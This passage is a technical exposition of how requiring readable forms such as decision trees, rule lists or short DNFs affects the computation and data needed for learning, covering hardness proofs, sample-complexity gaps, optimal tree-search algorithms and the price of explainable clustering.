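In the results so far, the learner sees only random examples. In many practical cases, it can also choose an input and get its label, which learning theorists call a membership query. For example, a bank that has an accurate but opaque model and wants a decision tree that behaves the same way can run the model on any applicant it makes up.

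Queries make some problems much easier. With them, a learner can find a depth-3 formula equivalent to a small decision tree in polynomial time. Whether they also make it feasible to find the tree itself remained open until Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) published *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*. They proved that if the true rule is a tree of size s and the answer must be a tree of size s, the problem is NP-hard even with queries, and even if the answer may be wrong on some small constant fraction of inputs. Feldman had proved in 2006 that properly learning DNFs also stays hard with queries, unless RP = NP, but that theorem covers only learners whose permitted error shrinks as the problem grows.

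The older proofs could not handle queries because their true rule encoded the solution to the hard problem. A learner could extract that solution with a few well-chosen queries. Anyone using the learner to solve the hard problem would also have had to answer those queries, which requires already knowing the solution.

Koch and colleagues therefore chose a rule that anyone who has the graph can evaluate. Its input marks some of the vertices, and its output is 1 exactly when the marked vertices are the two ends of an edge. If a decision tree computes this rule, the vertices it checks on the path where every answer is "not marked" must include at least one end of every edge. If they missed an edge, the input with nothing marked and the input with only that edge's two ends marked would reach the same leaf, though the first should give 0 and the second 1. In the four-vertex graph with edges 1–2,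 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, checking vertices 1 and 3 is enough, but checking 3 and 4 misses edge 1–2.

A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. A small enough tree reveals a small vertex cover. The rest of the proof enlarges the function so that the size of the cover noticeably affects the size of the whole tree, and picks a distribution under which a tree with a few errors must be almost as large as a perfect one.

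The theorem holds even if the learner receives a full description of the rule and the distribution, and even if that description is a needlessly large decision tree. So complete access to a model does not remove the computation needed to find its smallest tree.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner with queries can always find a tree within a factor C of the smallest, for any constant C. The error that the theorem tolerates depends on C. Even a tree twice the minimum size, which would be small enough for most readers, can therefore be hard to find. They turn a small gap in tree size into a large one by combining r independent copies of the problem into one, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the copies output 1. If trees must be 1% larger than the target for one copy, they must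 be about 1.01ʳ times as large as the target for r copies, which exceeds 100 times once r reaches 463.

### Algorithms that do better than the worst case suggests

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time but leaves open a wide range of slower running times. For a tree of exactly the right size, Koch and colleagues cite a simple method that takes time 2^O(n), where n is the number of attributes. They argued that nothing much faster exists, but they assumed that SAT takes exponential time (the exponential time hypothesis), which has since been refuted. Ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm requires only RP ≠ NP.

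In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published a much faster method for learners that may output a larger tree. Its running time is n^O(log s), which is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically. Alekhnovich and colleagues describe a version that relies on the fact that one of the two subtrees below the true tree's root has at most half the tree's size. The root's question is unknown, so the learner tries every attribute with each of its two values, running all these smaller problems side by side and stopping as soon as one finishes. It makes that attribute the root and then solves the problem for the attribute's other value. The size can halve only log₂ s times, and each halving multiplies the work by roughly n.

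With 100 attributes and a true tree of size 64, ignoring constants in the exponent, the faster algorithm takes about 100⁶, or a trillion, steps, while the exponential method takes about 10³⁰. But the tree the faster algorithm returns can also have size n^O(log s). A tree with a trillion leaves is still a decision tree, but it is of no use to a reader. Koch and colleagues observe that trees are interpretable only to the extent that they are small, and that since 1989 no one has found a way to get smaller trees from random examples.

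A later algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan comes close to polynomial time. It uses queries and assumes that inputs follow the uniform distribution, in which every attribute is an independent coin toss. Its running time is a polynomial in n multiplied by s^O(log log s). For the tree of size 64, again ignoring constants, the second factor is about 47,000. Koch and colleagues contrast this result with their own theorem to show how much the difficulty depends on the distribution. A bank's attributes are not independent, since income, age and employment move together, but they are also unlikely to follow the distribution constructed in the hardness proof. There is no comparable theorem for most distributions between these two.

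Alekhnovich and colleagues gave the first non-trivial proper algorithm for DNFs, which learns a DNF of size s in time n^O(√(n log s)). The fastest known improper algorithm for polynomial-size DNFs takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) time, which is faster but still far from polynomial.

### When one of these theorems would bind on a real demand

Finding a list of at most ten rules is NP-hard in general. If a regulator demands such a list from a bank, this hardness is a valid objection only under several further conditions.

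A required form makes learning slow only if an unrestricted learner would be fast. Researchers have proved such a gap for DNFs with a fixed number of terms, for checklists and, when the learner can make queries, for decision trees. They have not proved one for DNFs of polynomial size, where the known improper algorithms are slow too, or for intersections of two halfspaces. As of 2014, no known algorithm could learn such intersections efficiently in any form, according to *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*. In practice, a bank would probably use a neural network or a large collection of trees as its unrestricted learner. These often predict well, but nobody has a general proof that they will.

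The reader must also be unwilling to accept a form that is easier to find. The worst-case hardness remains if the learner may use a hundred terms instead of two, but disappears if it may use a CNF. Likewise, allowing unequal weights makes a hard checklist problem easy when some weighted scorecard fits the data perfectly. A bank negotiating with its regulator may therefore gain more by proposing a different readable form than by asking for a longer list. However, Pitt and Valiant warned in 1988 that larger formulas may be a disadvantage where people need to understand them.

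A stricter demand can reduce the computation the search needs. If the regulator allows only two rules, each with at most three conditions, then 20 attributes give 9,920 possible rules and about 49 million pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all. The hard cases allow few rules but any number of conditions in each, or so many rules that trying every combination is infeasible. The stricter list may predict less well, but that is a loss of capability rather than extra computation.

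These hardness results also depend on difficult data. Pitt and Valiant say that their proofs show infeasibility only for particular distributions. In their colouring samples, each positive example has a single attribute set to 0, and the negative examples encode a graph that may be very hard to colour. Nothing suggests that loan applications have this structure. Worst-case results can be too pessimistic for linear classifiers as well. Finding one that is right 51% of the time is NP-hard in the agnostic setting, but lenders routinely fit useful linear credit scores to noisy data.

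The required accuracy matters too. No 3-term DNF fits the whole ten-example sample, but the three terms in the table above classify nine examples correctly and miss only edge 1–4. The 1988 theorem does not apply to a bank that accepts 90% accuracy. Theorems that allow larger errors would apply, but only to the forms they cover and only if the bank needs a guarantee for every possible dataset.

None of these theorems applies directly to a demand for a readable chain of thought, because such a demand does not restrict the network's weights. They could apply to a method such as imitative generalisation if the written instructions had to take a form like a short DNF. The result about three-node networks is the closest to a demand for a small circuit. Developers can train networks with billions of weights despite this result, partly because they can use many more nodes than the task needs, which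 is a kind of improper learning. A demand for a small circuit would rule out those extra nodes, so experience with large networks is weak evidence that a small one would be equally easy to find.

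## What is proved about data, and about tasks hard in every form

Requiring a learner to state its rule in a particular form can make the rule harder to find but reduce the number of examples the learner needs. For example, finding a three-term DNF that fits the data is NP-hard. A learner that may answer with a 3-CNF instead avoids that search, but it needs more examples because there are far more 3-CNFs to choose among.

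### How a strict form saves data

The earlier bound on the number of examples, m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)), gives very different figures for the two forms. Take 100 attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01:

- **3-term DNF.** Each term is one of 3¹⁰⁰ ANDs, so there are at most 3³⁰⁰ DNFs. Then ln|H| is at most 300 × ln 3, or about 330, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 3,300 examples.
- **3-CNF.** A 3-CNF includes or omits each of 1,313,600 possible clauses, so there are at most 2^1,313,600 of them. Then ln|H| is at most 1,313,600 × ln 2, or about 910,500, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 9.1 million examples.

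The confidence term adds only 46 examples to each figure. A bank with 5,000 labelled applications would have enough data for the DNF guarantee but far too little for the CNF one. Learning the CNF takes far less computation, however. Checking every clause against all 9.1 million examples takes about 12 trillion steps, or a few hours at a billion steps a second, while trying every 3-term DNF would take about 10¹⁴³ attempts.

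Both figures are upper bounds, so fewer examples may be enough. But the elimination method can still need far more data than the DNF bound. Suppose the bank approves everyone, which a DNF can express as "employed OR not employed". Suppose every applicant lacks exactly three of the 100 attributes, and all 161,700 combinations are equally likely. The OR of an applicant's three missing attributes is false for that applicant, so the method wrongly rejects the applicant until the same combination appears in the sample. To get the error down to 10%, the sample must include 90% of the combinations, which takes about 370,000 examples. A better fast learner might need fewer.

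### When more data makes learning faster

Extra examples should never make learning slower, because the learner can ignore some of them (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010, *The computational complexity of learning*). Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that extra examples can make learning much faster for a class of rules built from the satisfiability problem.

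Each rule in the class belongs to one Boolean formula φ. An input consists of a formula and a position i. The rule outputs bit i of an encoded solution to φ if the formula is φ, and 0 otherwise. A single example with output 1 therefore reveals φ, and a learner with unlimited time can then solve φ and work out the whole rule. A fast learner can instead collect examples until they contain most of the bits of the encoded solution. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so those bits determine the rest.

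A fast learner that needed few examples could be used to solve an NP-hard problem. Suppose it needed only ten useful examples. Someone trying to solve a formula φ could give it ten positions, try all 1,024 possible combinations of bits, decode each resulting hypothesis and check whether it solves φ. Blanc and colleagues conclude that, unless RP = NP, a polynomial-time learner needs a number of examples that grows with the size of the formula, while a slow learner needs only a constant number.

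This result holds whatever form the answer takes. A shortage of data can therefore slow learning even when no one demands legibility, so a fair test of a legibility demand has to give the legible and the unrestricted learner the same examples.

### When a required form needs more data

Requiring a strict form doesn't always reduce the data a learner needs. The 3-CNF learner needed more examples because its hypothesis class was much larger, but an improper learner can also need fewer, since it can hedge when several rules fit the sample.

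With only two labels, hedging helps a little. The relevant measure of a class is its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Any proper learner whose answer fits the sample needs at most on the order of

(1/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

examples. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the factor log(1/ε) by taking a majority vote of classifiers. At ε = 0.01 that factor is about 4.6. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) shows that three classifiers are enough, each trained on a third of the sample. If one rule list is readable, a vote among three probably is too, so a regulator could allow this at little cost to the reader.

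Some classes do need the extra examples if the learner is proper. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) proves this, and a simple case illustrates the argument. Suppose exactly one of 1,001 applicants is a fraudster, and a proper learner must name one. The fraudster never turns up in the data, and the other 1,000 turn up equally often. Naming an honest applicant gives an error of 0.1%, so to do better the learner must identify the fraudster by ruling out everyone else. Seeing all 1,000 honest applicants takes about 11,000 examples for 99% confidence, because many are repeats. An improper learner can answer "nobody" until it sees the fraudster, so it needs only about 4,600 examples for the same accuracy and confidence, however often the fraudster turns up.

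Bousquet and colleagues trace the difference to a property of the class called the dual Helly number, the smallest k such that, whenever no member of the class fits a set of labelled examples, some k or fewer of those examples are enough to rule out every member. In the fraud case it is 1,001, because 1,000 honest applicants still leave one suspect. For linear thresholds over n numerical features, it is n + 2. On a flat sheet of paper, where n is 2, if no straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones, some four or fewer of the points are enough to show this. Under general conditions, a proper learner can avoid the factor log(1/ε) exactly when the dual Helly number is finite.

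For linear thresholds, the support vector machine, a standard algorithm, runs efficiently and needs only the optimal amount of data. So if some weighted scorecard fits the data perfectly, requiring a scorecard increases the amount of data needed by at most a constant factor.

A small change to the permitted form can also remove the need for extra data. Allowing the answer "nobody" reduces the dual Helly number in the fraud case from 1,001 to 2. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) discusses an endless version of the problem, in which the learner predicts one case at a time. No proper learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes there, but a learner allowed to answer "nobody" makes only one mistake.

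### Larger gaps

The gap can be much larger when there are many possible labels. In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) constructed classes for which a proper learner needs far more examples than an improper one, and one class that only an improper learner can learn.

Their construction amounts to a larger version of the fraud problem. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants belong to a fraud ring. Each member's label is a code that identifies the whole ring, and everyone else is labeled "clear", so one example of a member reveals the whole rule. An improper learner can answer "clear" for everyone until it sees a member, and 46 examples are enough for 10% error with 99% confidence. But a proper learner must always name a ring of 500. If all 46 examples are clear, it has ruled out fewer than 50 people and will wrongly label nearly half of the honest applicants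 as members. If only honest applicants turn up, the proper learner needs about 1,100 examples to reach 10% error. It needs more as the number of applicants grows, while the improper learner still needs 46.

The ring problem needs a separate label for every possible ring, which is an astronomical number. A system that writes text also chooses among an enormous number of answers, so the guarantee for two labels doesn't cover it. But the number of answers alone is no reason to expect its task to resemble the ring problem.

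A proper learner can also fail with two labels if an adversary can alter the inputs. In adversarially robust learning, a prediction counts as correct only if it stays correct under every alteration the adversary is allowed to make. For example, a loan applicant might change a few details on the form. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even though some member of the class is perfectly robust on the data.

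Each rule in Montasser and colleagues' basic construction has flaws, which are inputs close to ordinary ones where it gives the wrong answer. A learner cannot tell from the examples it has seen which rule has no flaws near the inputs it has not seen. But no two rules share a flaw, so a majority vote among any three of them has none. They also show that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, although it may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension.

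Logistic regression is closer to everyday practice. It predicts a probability from a weighted sum of features, so a person can read the weights. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, study a learner that predicts n cases one after another and learns each outcome before predicting the next. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed set of weights. A proper learner must choose its weights before it sees the next case, whereas an improper learner can average the probabilities given by all possible sets of weights, counting more heavily the sets that have predicted better so far.

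Let n be the number of cases, d the number of features and B a limit on the size of the weights. Two standard proper algorithms guarantee regret on the order of B√n and d·eᴮ·log n, while Foster and colleagues' improper averaging method guarantees d·log(Bn). With d = 10, B = 20 and a million cases, and ignoring constants, these come to 20,000, 67 billion and 168. An earlier lower bound shows that no proper learner can match the improper guarantee in general. The averaging method runs in polynomial time, but Foster and colleagues say it is not practical. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression (2023)* notes that the lower bound relies on data that do not follow a logistic model. When the data do follow one, the size of the weights has a very different effect.

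Averaging and voting help in other settings too. According to *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), a learner that must do well on several populations at once needs substantially more examples if it has to output a single member of the class. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies learning from corrupted data when the learner may answer at random. A learner that chooses at random among members of the class cannot reach the lowest achievable error, but one that chooses at random among majority votes can. Without randomness, a proper learner does as well as any other in this setting.

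### When the learner chooses its examples

The need for this much data can disappear when the learner can make membership queries. Suppose the true rule is a cutoff between 0 and 1. Random examples rarely land near the cutoff, so locating it to within 0.001 takes thousands of them. Ten well-chosen queries are enough, because each one halves the remaining interval.

Wang and Dughmi (2026) argue in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that an improper learner has no essential advantage in achieving such savings. They assume two labels, a true rule in the class and a finite VC dimension. The learner first draws a sample of unlabelled inputs, large enough that any two members of the class that agree on it also agree on nearly all other inputs. An improper learner that achieves the savings must label the whole sample correctly after a modest number of queries.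 A proper learner can then copy those labels and output any member of the class that fits them.

This argument counts labels and ignores computing time. Finding a member of the class that fits the copied labels may be NP-hard, as it is for 3-term DNFs. The argument is therefore compatible with Koch and colleagues' theorem that finding a small decision tree is NP-hard even with queries. A bank that can query an accurate model may need no extra labels to obtain a readable tree, but finding that tree may still take a very long time.

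### Tasks that are hard in every form

Some classes are hard to learn even when the learner may answer in any form that a computer can evaluate quickly. Theorists call this representation-independent hardness. Kearns and Valiant showed it for several natural classes in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, using an argument about eavesdropping.

In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. In a toy version of the RSA system, the published numbers are 33 and 3. To encrypt the message 4, a sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to the secret power 7, divides by 33 again and gets the remainder 4, the original message.

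An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages with the published method. Each one gives an example of decryption, such as the input 31 with the answer 4, or the input 26 with the answer 5. If a learner could generalise from such examples, it could read other people's messages, whatever form its hypothesis took. Nobody knows a fast way to do this when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Yet the recipient decrypts with a compact, readable rule, raising the input to a fixed power and taking the remainder.

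Kearns and Valiant refined this idea to find the simplest classes that are hard to learn. They proved that Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states), and constant-depth threshold circuits (simplified neural networks) are hard to learn. A learner that did even slightly better than guessing on any of these classes would break RSA, so the results depend on RSA being secure.

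Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz used a different approach in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*. An improper learner may fit a sample that no member of the class fits, but no learner can fit labels that are random enough. Suppose coin tosses decide all 80,000 labels in a sample. Any given function has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting three quarters of them right. If the learner's examples and random choices amount to 9,000 bits, it can output at most 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ different functions, so the chance that any of these gets three quarters right is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

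A fast learner would therefore provide a fast test. If its answer fits the sample, the labels almost certainly have some structure, and if not, they are probably random. If no fast algorithm can tell samples that fit the class from random ones, then no fast learner exists, whatever form its answer takes. The paper used a strong assumption about random constraint problems to conclude that polynomial-size DNFs and intersections of a slowly growing number of halfspaces are hard to learn. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted that assumption in 2015. Later work recovered the DNF result from a narrower assumption, that no fast algorithm can reliably tell satisfiable CNFs with K literals per clause from random ones.

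Neither method starts from P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP, because Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that standard proof techniques cannot derive this sort of hardness from NP-hardness unless many complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. Blanc and colleagues avoided this obstacle by limiting the number of examples. Their class is easy to learn with enough data.

### When legibility is not to blame

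If a task is hard to learn in every form, a demand for legibility cannot be what makes it infeasible. The decryption rule is the clearest example, because its readable form is short and removing the demand would not help anyone find the rule.

| True rule | In the same form | In any form | Does the required form make learning infeasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-term DNF | NP-hard | Polynomial time, using a 3-CNF | Yes, in the worst case |
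| Small decision tree, with queries | NP-hard | Polynomial time, using a depth-3 formula | Yes, in the worst case |
| DNF of polynomial size | NP-hard | Hard if random K-SAT formulas are hard to recognise | No, if that assumption holds |
| Boolean formula of polynomial size | Hard if RSA is secure | Hard if RSA is secure | No, if RSA is secure |

Even when a task is hard in every form, requiring a particular form may add to the computation. For DNFs of polynomial size over 1,000 attributes, the fastest known improper algorithm takes about a thousand steps and the fastest known proper algorithm takes about three billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. Nobody has proved that such a gap is unavoidable.

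These hardness proofs also assume that each example contains only an input and its final label. Written intermediate steps give the learner more information and can make some hard tasks easy; the standard example is parity.

A developer who blames a legibility demand for a failure should therefore show that an unrestricted model succeeds with the same examples and a similar amount of computation. If it does, the task was feasible in at least one form, and the demand may have caused the failure. If it doesn't, dropping the demand is unlikely to help.

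## Rule sets and decision trees: search cost and accuracy

Finding the best small decision tree is NP-hard in general, but for many real tabular datasets a computer can now do it in seconds or minutes. The search becomes slow, as the theorems predict, when the tree may be deep, when the data have hundreds of features, or when proof is required that no better tree exists.

### How exact search skips most of the candidates

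A rule list is a chain of if-then rules with a default answer at the end, and the first rule that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that minimises

(fraction of training examples the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error by more than one percentage point.

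CORELS uses branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time and computes a lower bound on each unfinished list's score by adding the penalty for its rules to the error they have already made. Later rules can't undo those errors, because the earlier rules have already decided those cases. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and a 20% error, for a score of 0.23. An unfinished list whose two rules already get 22% of the examples wrong can score no better than 0.24, so CORELS drops it and every list that starts with those two rules. With 122 possible conditions, that removes about 1.7 million lists of up to five rules.

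Two further shortcuts help the search a great deal in practice. If several unfinished lists contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS keeps only the best. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, any list must get one of them wrong, so CORELS adds that error to the bound in advance. Using records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years, CORELS proved its list optimal in about 36 seconds. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years.

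The permitted length has a large effect. On New York police data about whether a frisked person had a weapon, a lower penalty led to longer lists and much longer searches:

| Penalty λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

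Most of the time went on the proof. A bank that only needs a good list could have stopped far earlier.

### How the time grows with features and depth

Trees are harder to search than lists because both branches of every question can keep growing. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes GOSDT, an algorithm that penalises each leaf and breaks the problem into smaller ones. After the first question, the best way to continue on each side depends only on which examples end up there. Asking "employed?" and then "over 30?" can lead to the same group of applicants as asking in the opposite order, so GOSDT solves the problem for that group once and stores the result. It also keeps upper and lower bounds on the best score for each group, and drops a question as soon as its lower bound exceeds another question's upper bound.

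Even so, Lin and colleagues found that running time grew roughly factorially with the number of yes-or-no features. Real tables produce many of these, because a numeric column such as income becomes one feature for each cutoff. One credit dataset with ten columns becomes 375 features.

In the worst case, an exact search over k features to depth d has to solve on the order of (2k)ᵈ smaller problems, according to Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*. For 200 features, that is 160,000 problems at depth 2 and about 10 trillion at depth 5. If the depth is fixed, the number is polynomial in k, so a regulator who caps the depth technically removes the NP-hardness, but a search to depth 5 can still take too long to run.

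Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, measured this on five datasets with 230 to 758 features and up to 786,363 records. They compared STreeD, a recent exact method, with a version that searches only 20 features at a time. A random forest, which is a large collection of trees, picks the first 20, and later rounds swap in others. Each run had a limit of about ten minutes:

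| Maximum depth | Exact search, median time | Reduced search, median time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 607 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 5 | No tree within the limits | 42 seconds |
| 6 | No tree within the limits | 95 seconds |
| 7 | No tree within the limits | 224 seconds |

When both methods returned trees, their average test accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the reduced search can't prove that its tree is the best over all the features.

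### Near-optimal trees without the proof

The traditional way to build a tree quickly is to choose the question that best separates the labels now, then repeat on each side. CART is the standard algorithm of this greedy kind. It fails badly when a question is useful only in combination with another. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is true, and the features behave like independent fair coin tosses. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, so a greedy learner has no basis for picking either.

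Babbar and colleagues observed that greedy choices reduce accuracy mostly near the root and very little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches all combinations of questions for the first few levels, assuming greedy choices below, and then improves the lower levels. For a tree of depth 5, the search grows like k³ instead of k⁵. On a bicycle rental dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT took about 1,000. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks only one question ahead at each step, and its running time grows like k².

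*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, an algorithm that tries to list every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. It uses a modified LicketySPLIT to estimate which questions are worth exploring. For trees of depth 5, an exact method for listing them took 7 seconds on a dataset with 44 features, half an hour on one with 97 and 34 hours on one with 472. PRAXIS took 0.1, 2.4 and 35 seconds on the same datasets. Running time doesn't depend only on the number of features, since the exact method took only 100 seconds on another dataset with 156.

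PRAXIS can also be used to find a single tree. With a 3% margin, its best tree matched the proven optimum on all of the up to 50 datasets where both methods finished. On a dataset of news articles, it took under three minutes, while STreeD took more than twenty hours.

These results are consistent with the hardness theorems. LicketySPLIT runs in polynomial time, so unless RP = NP, it must return trees that are far too large or too inaccurate on some inputs. It should fail when the label depends on whether an odd number of three features are true, for the same reason that greedy search fails on the two-feature version. Such patterns seem to be rare in real tabular datasets.

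The user gives up the certificate. Angelino and colleagues wanted one so that people could know how well a rule list of a given kind can fit the data before resorting to a black box. Without it, a user who gets a disappointing tree can't tell whether the form is inadequate or the search missed a better tree. Lin and colleagues gave three tree learners 16 leaves each on a tic-tac-toe dataset, and the learners reached 82.4%, 86.9% and 90.9% accuracy. Someone who had tried only the first would have blamed the form for more than eight points of error that the search caused. More typically, greedy trees are one or two points less accurate than optimal ones, according to earlier work that Babbar and colleagues cite.

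### What small trees and rule lists cost in accuracy

On the Florida data, CORELS found lists of three or four rules that used only age, sex and number of prior offences. The lists averaged 66.5% test accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the proprietary COMPAS scores. Angelino and colleagues also tried random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, and found no statistically significant differences. On the New York data, AdaBoost, support vector machines and logistic regression found more weapons than CORELS, but they also flagged more people who had none.

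Results like the one from Florida support the view of Rudin and colleagues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Developers often assume, without having optimised a readable model, that it would be less accurate.

These comparisons are from 2018 or earlier, and black-box methods have improved since. The strongest methods on small and medium tables are now often tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of tables. They take the labelled examples as input and predict new labels directly. *Talking Trees* (2025) reports that they often surpass random forests and boosted trees, which researchers used to compare small trees against. A tie with a random forest in 2018 therefore doesn't establish a tie with the best black box today. The tie may still hold on the Florida data, where very different methods all reached only about 66% accuracy, which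 suggests that the recorded features don't predict reoffending well.

Tu and Fan have more recent results, but they compare trees only with other trees. Test accuracy peaked at depth 3 on two datasets, depth 4 on two and depth 5 on one, even though deeper trees fitted the training data better. So the shallow tree a reader prefers may be at least as accurate as a deep one. It may still be less accurate than a model that averages hundreds of trees, because averaging reduces the overfitting that makes a single deep tree worse.

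A bank could also use a black box only where it improves accuracy enough. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes an exact search in which a leaf may either give a fixed answer or pass its cases to a black box, with a set penalty for each case passed. The penalty is how much accuracy the bank would give up for a readable decision. Suppose 200 applicants reach a leaf, where the best fixed answer is wrong on 40 and the black box on 10. With a penalty of 0.1 errors per case, the total for the black box is 10 + 20 = 30, which is below 40, so the tree uses it. With a penalty of 0.2, the total is 10 + 40 = 50, so the leaf keeps its fixed answer.

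### When a simple model must exist

The Rashomon-set argument is meant to show, before any search, that an accurate simple model exists. Rudin and colleagues outline the argument, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, proves versions of it under stated assumptions.

The models in a complicated class can be treated as points, with similar models close together. Some simple model is nearly as accurate as the best model in the class if two conditions hold. First, the simple models are dense enough that every model in the class is within some distance r of one. Second, the Rashomon set, the models with nearly the lowest error, contains a whole ball of radius r. The simple model nearest the centre of that ball then lies inside it, and therefore in the Rashomon set.

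Researchers usually can't check the second condition directly. As a rule of thumb, Semenova and colleagues suggest that the Rashomon set is probably large if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data. The Florida data easily pass this test.

The first condition is the problem for images and language. A short list of rules about individual pixels can't approximate most functions that an image network computes. The rule of thumb doesn't help either, because simple methods applied to raw pixels do much worse than deep networks. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS isn't designed for raw images but could combine the outputs of classifiers that each recognise one part of an image. Those classifiers would still be opaque.

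Finding the simple model is a separate problem. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even large Rashomon sets, the sets of models with near-optimal accuracy, make up about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all candidates. There may be a vast number of equally good trees, but someone drawing trees at random would almost certainly never find one.

### A proved price: clustering with a tree

Theorists have worked out almost exactly how much requiring a readable form can reduce quality in one task, clustering. Clustering divides unlabelled points into k groups so that each point is close to the centre of its group. In k-medians, the goal is to minimize the sum of the distances to the centres, where distance is the total of the differences in each feature. In k-means, the goal is to minimize the sum of squared straight-line distances.

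*Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) defines a clustering as explainable if a decision tree with exactly k leaves produces it and each question in the tree compares one feature with a cutoff. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) introduced the price of explainability, which is the worst-case ratio of the cost of the best explainable clustering to the cost of the best clustering overall.

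Suppose 20 customers answer ten yes-or-no questions, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Ten customers each say yes to a different question and no to the rest. The other ten each say no to a different question and yes to the rest. The best two clusters are these two groups, with centres "all no" and "all yes". Each customer differs from their centre in one answer, so the total cost is 20.

A tree with two leaves has only one question, and any question puts one customer from each group on the wrong side. The other 18 customers still differ from their centre in one answer each. The two misplaced customers each differ from their new centre in nine answers, so the total is 18 + 18 = 36. This is 36/20 = 1.8 times the total without the tree, and the ratio approaches 2 with more customers and questions of the same kind.

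That is the worst possible for two clusters. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proves that the price of explainability for k-medians is exactly 1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). The price is therefore 2 for two clusters, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. For k-means, it is at least proportional to k and at most proportional to k ln ln k. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) reports that the first upper bounds were proportional to k for k-medians and k² for k-means.

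This is a capability cost because no amount of computation can avoid it. There is also a search cost, because under standard conjectures no fast algorithm can always find an explainable clustering within a factor much smaller than ln k of the best one.

The price depends heavily on the rule that each cluster gets one leaf. In the example, a tree with six leaves can express "at least two of the first three answers are yes", which sorts all 20 customers correctly. The four extra leaves lower the price from 1.8 to 1.

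### Can a language model do the searching?

Researchers used strong models to guide the search for readable ones before language models existed. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains boosted trees, then uses them to estimate which cutoffs matter and how low the error can go, so that GOSDT can discard more candidates. Tu and Fan's method uses the random forest in a similar way. Cutting 653 features to 20 reduces the worst-case number of smaller problems at depth 4 by a factor of about a million. Each reduced search finds the true optimum only if at least one optimal tree uses no features outside the 20.

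A language model can make such proposals from the names of the columns, before it sees any data. It may know, for instance, that arrears predict default. Researchers have used this in different ways:

- *Talking Trees* gives a language model tools for finding splits, checking accuracy, pruning and editing branches, and lets it build and revise a tree over many steps. The trees beat CART and are competitive with recent non-greedy methods.
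- *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) has a language model write down candidate rules from its general knowledge, then uses a few labelled examples to arrange them into a tree.
- *LLM Meeting Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) has a language model turn the rules from a set of trees into a better rule, which then helps correct the errors of a tree-based predictor.

The first two produce a tree that works without the language model, so it takes little compute to run. The third keeps the original predictor, so its accuracy doesn't show that a readable rule would be enough.

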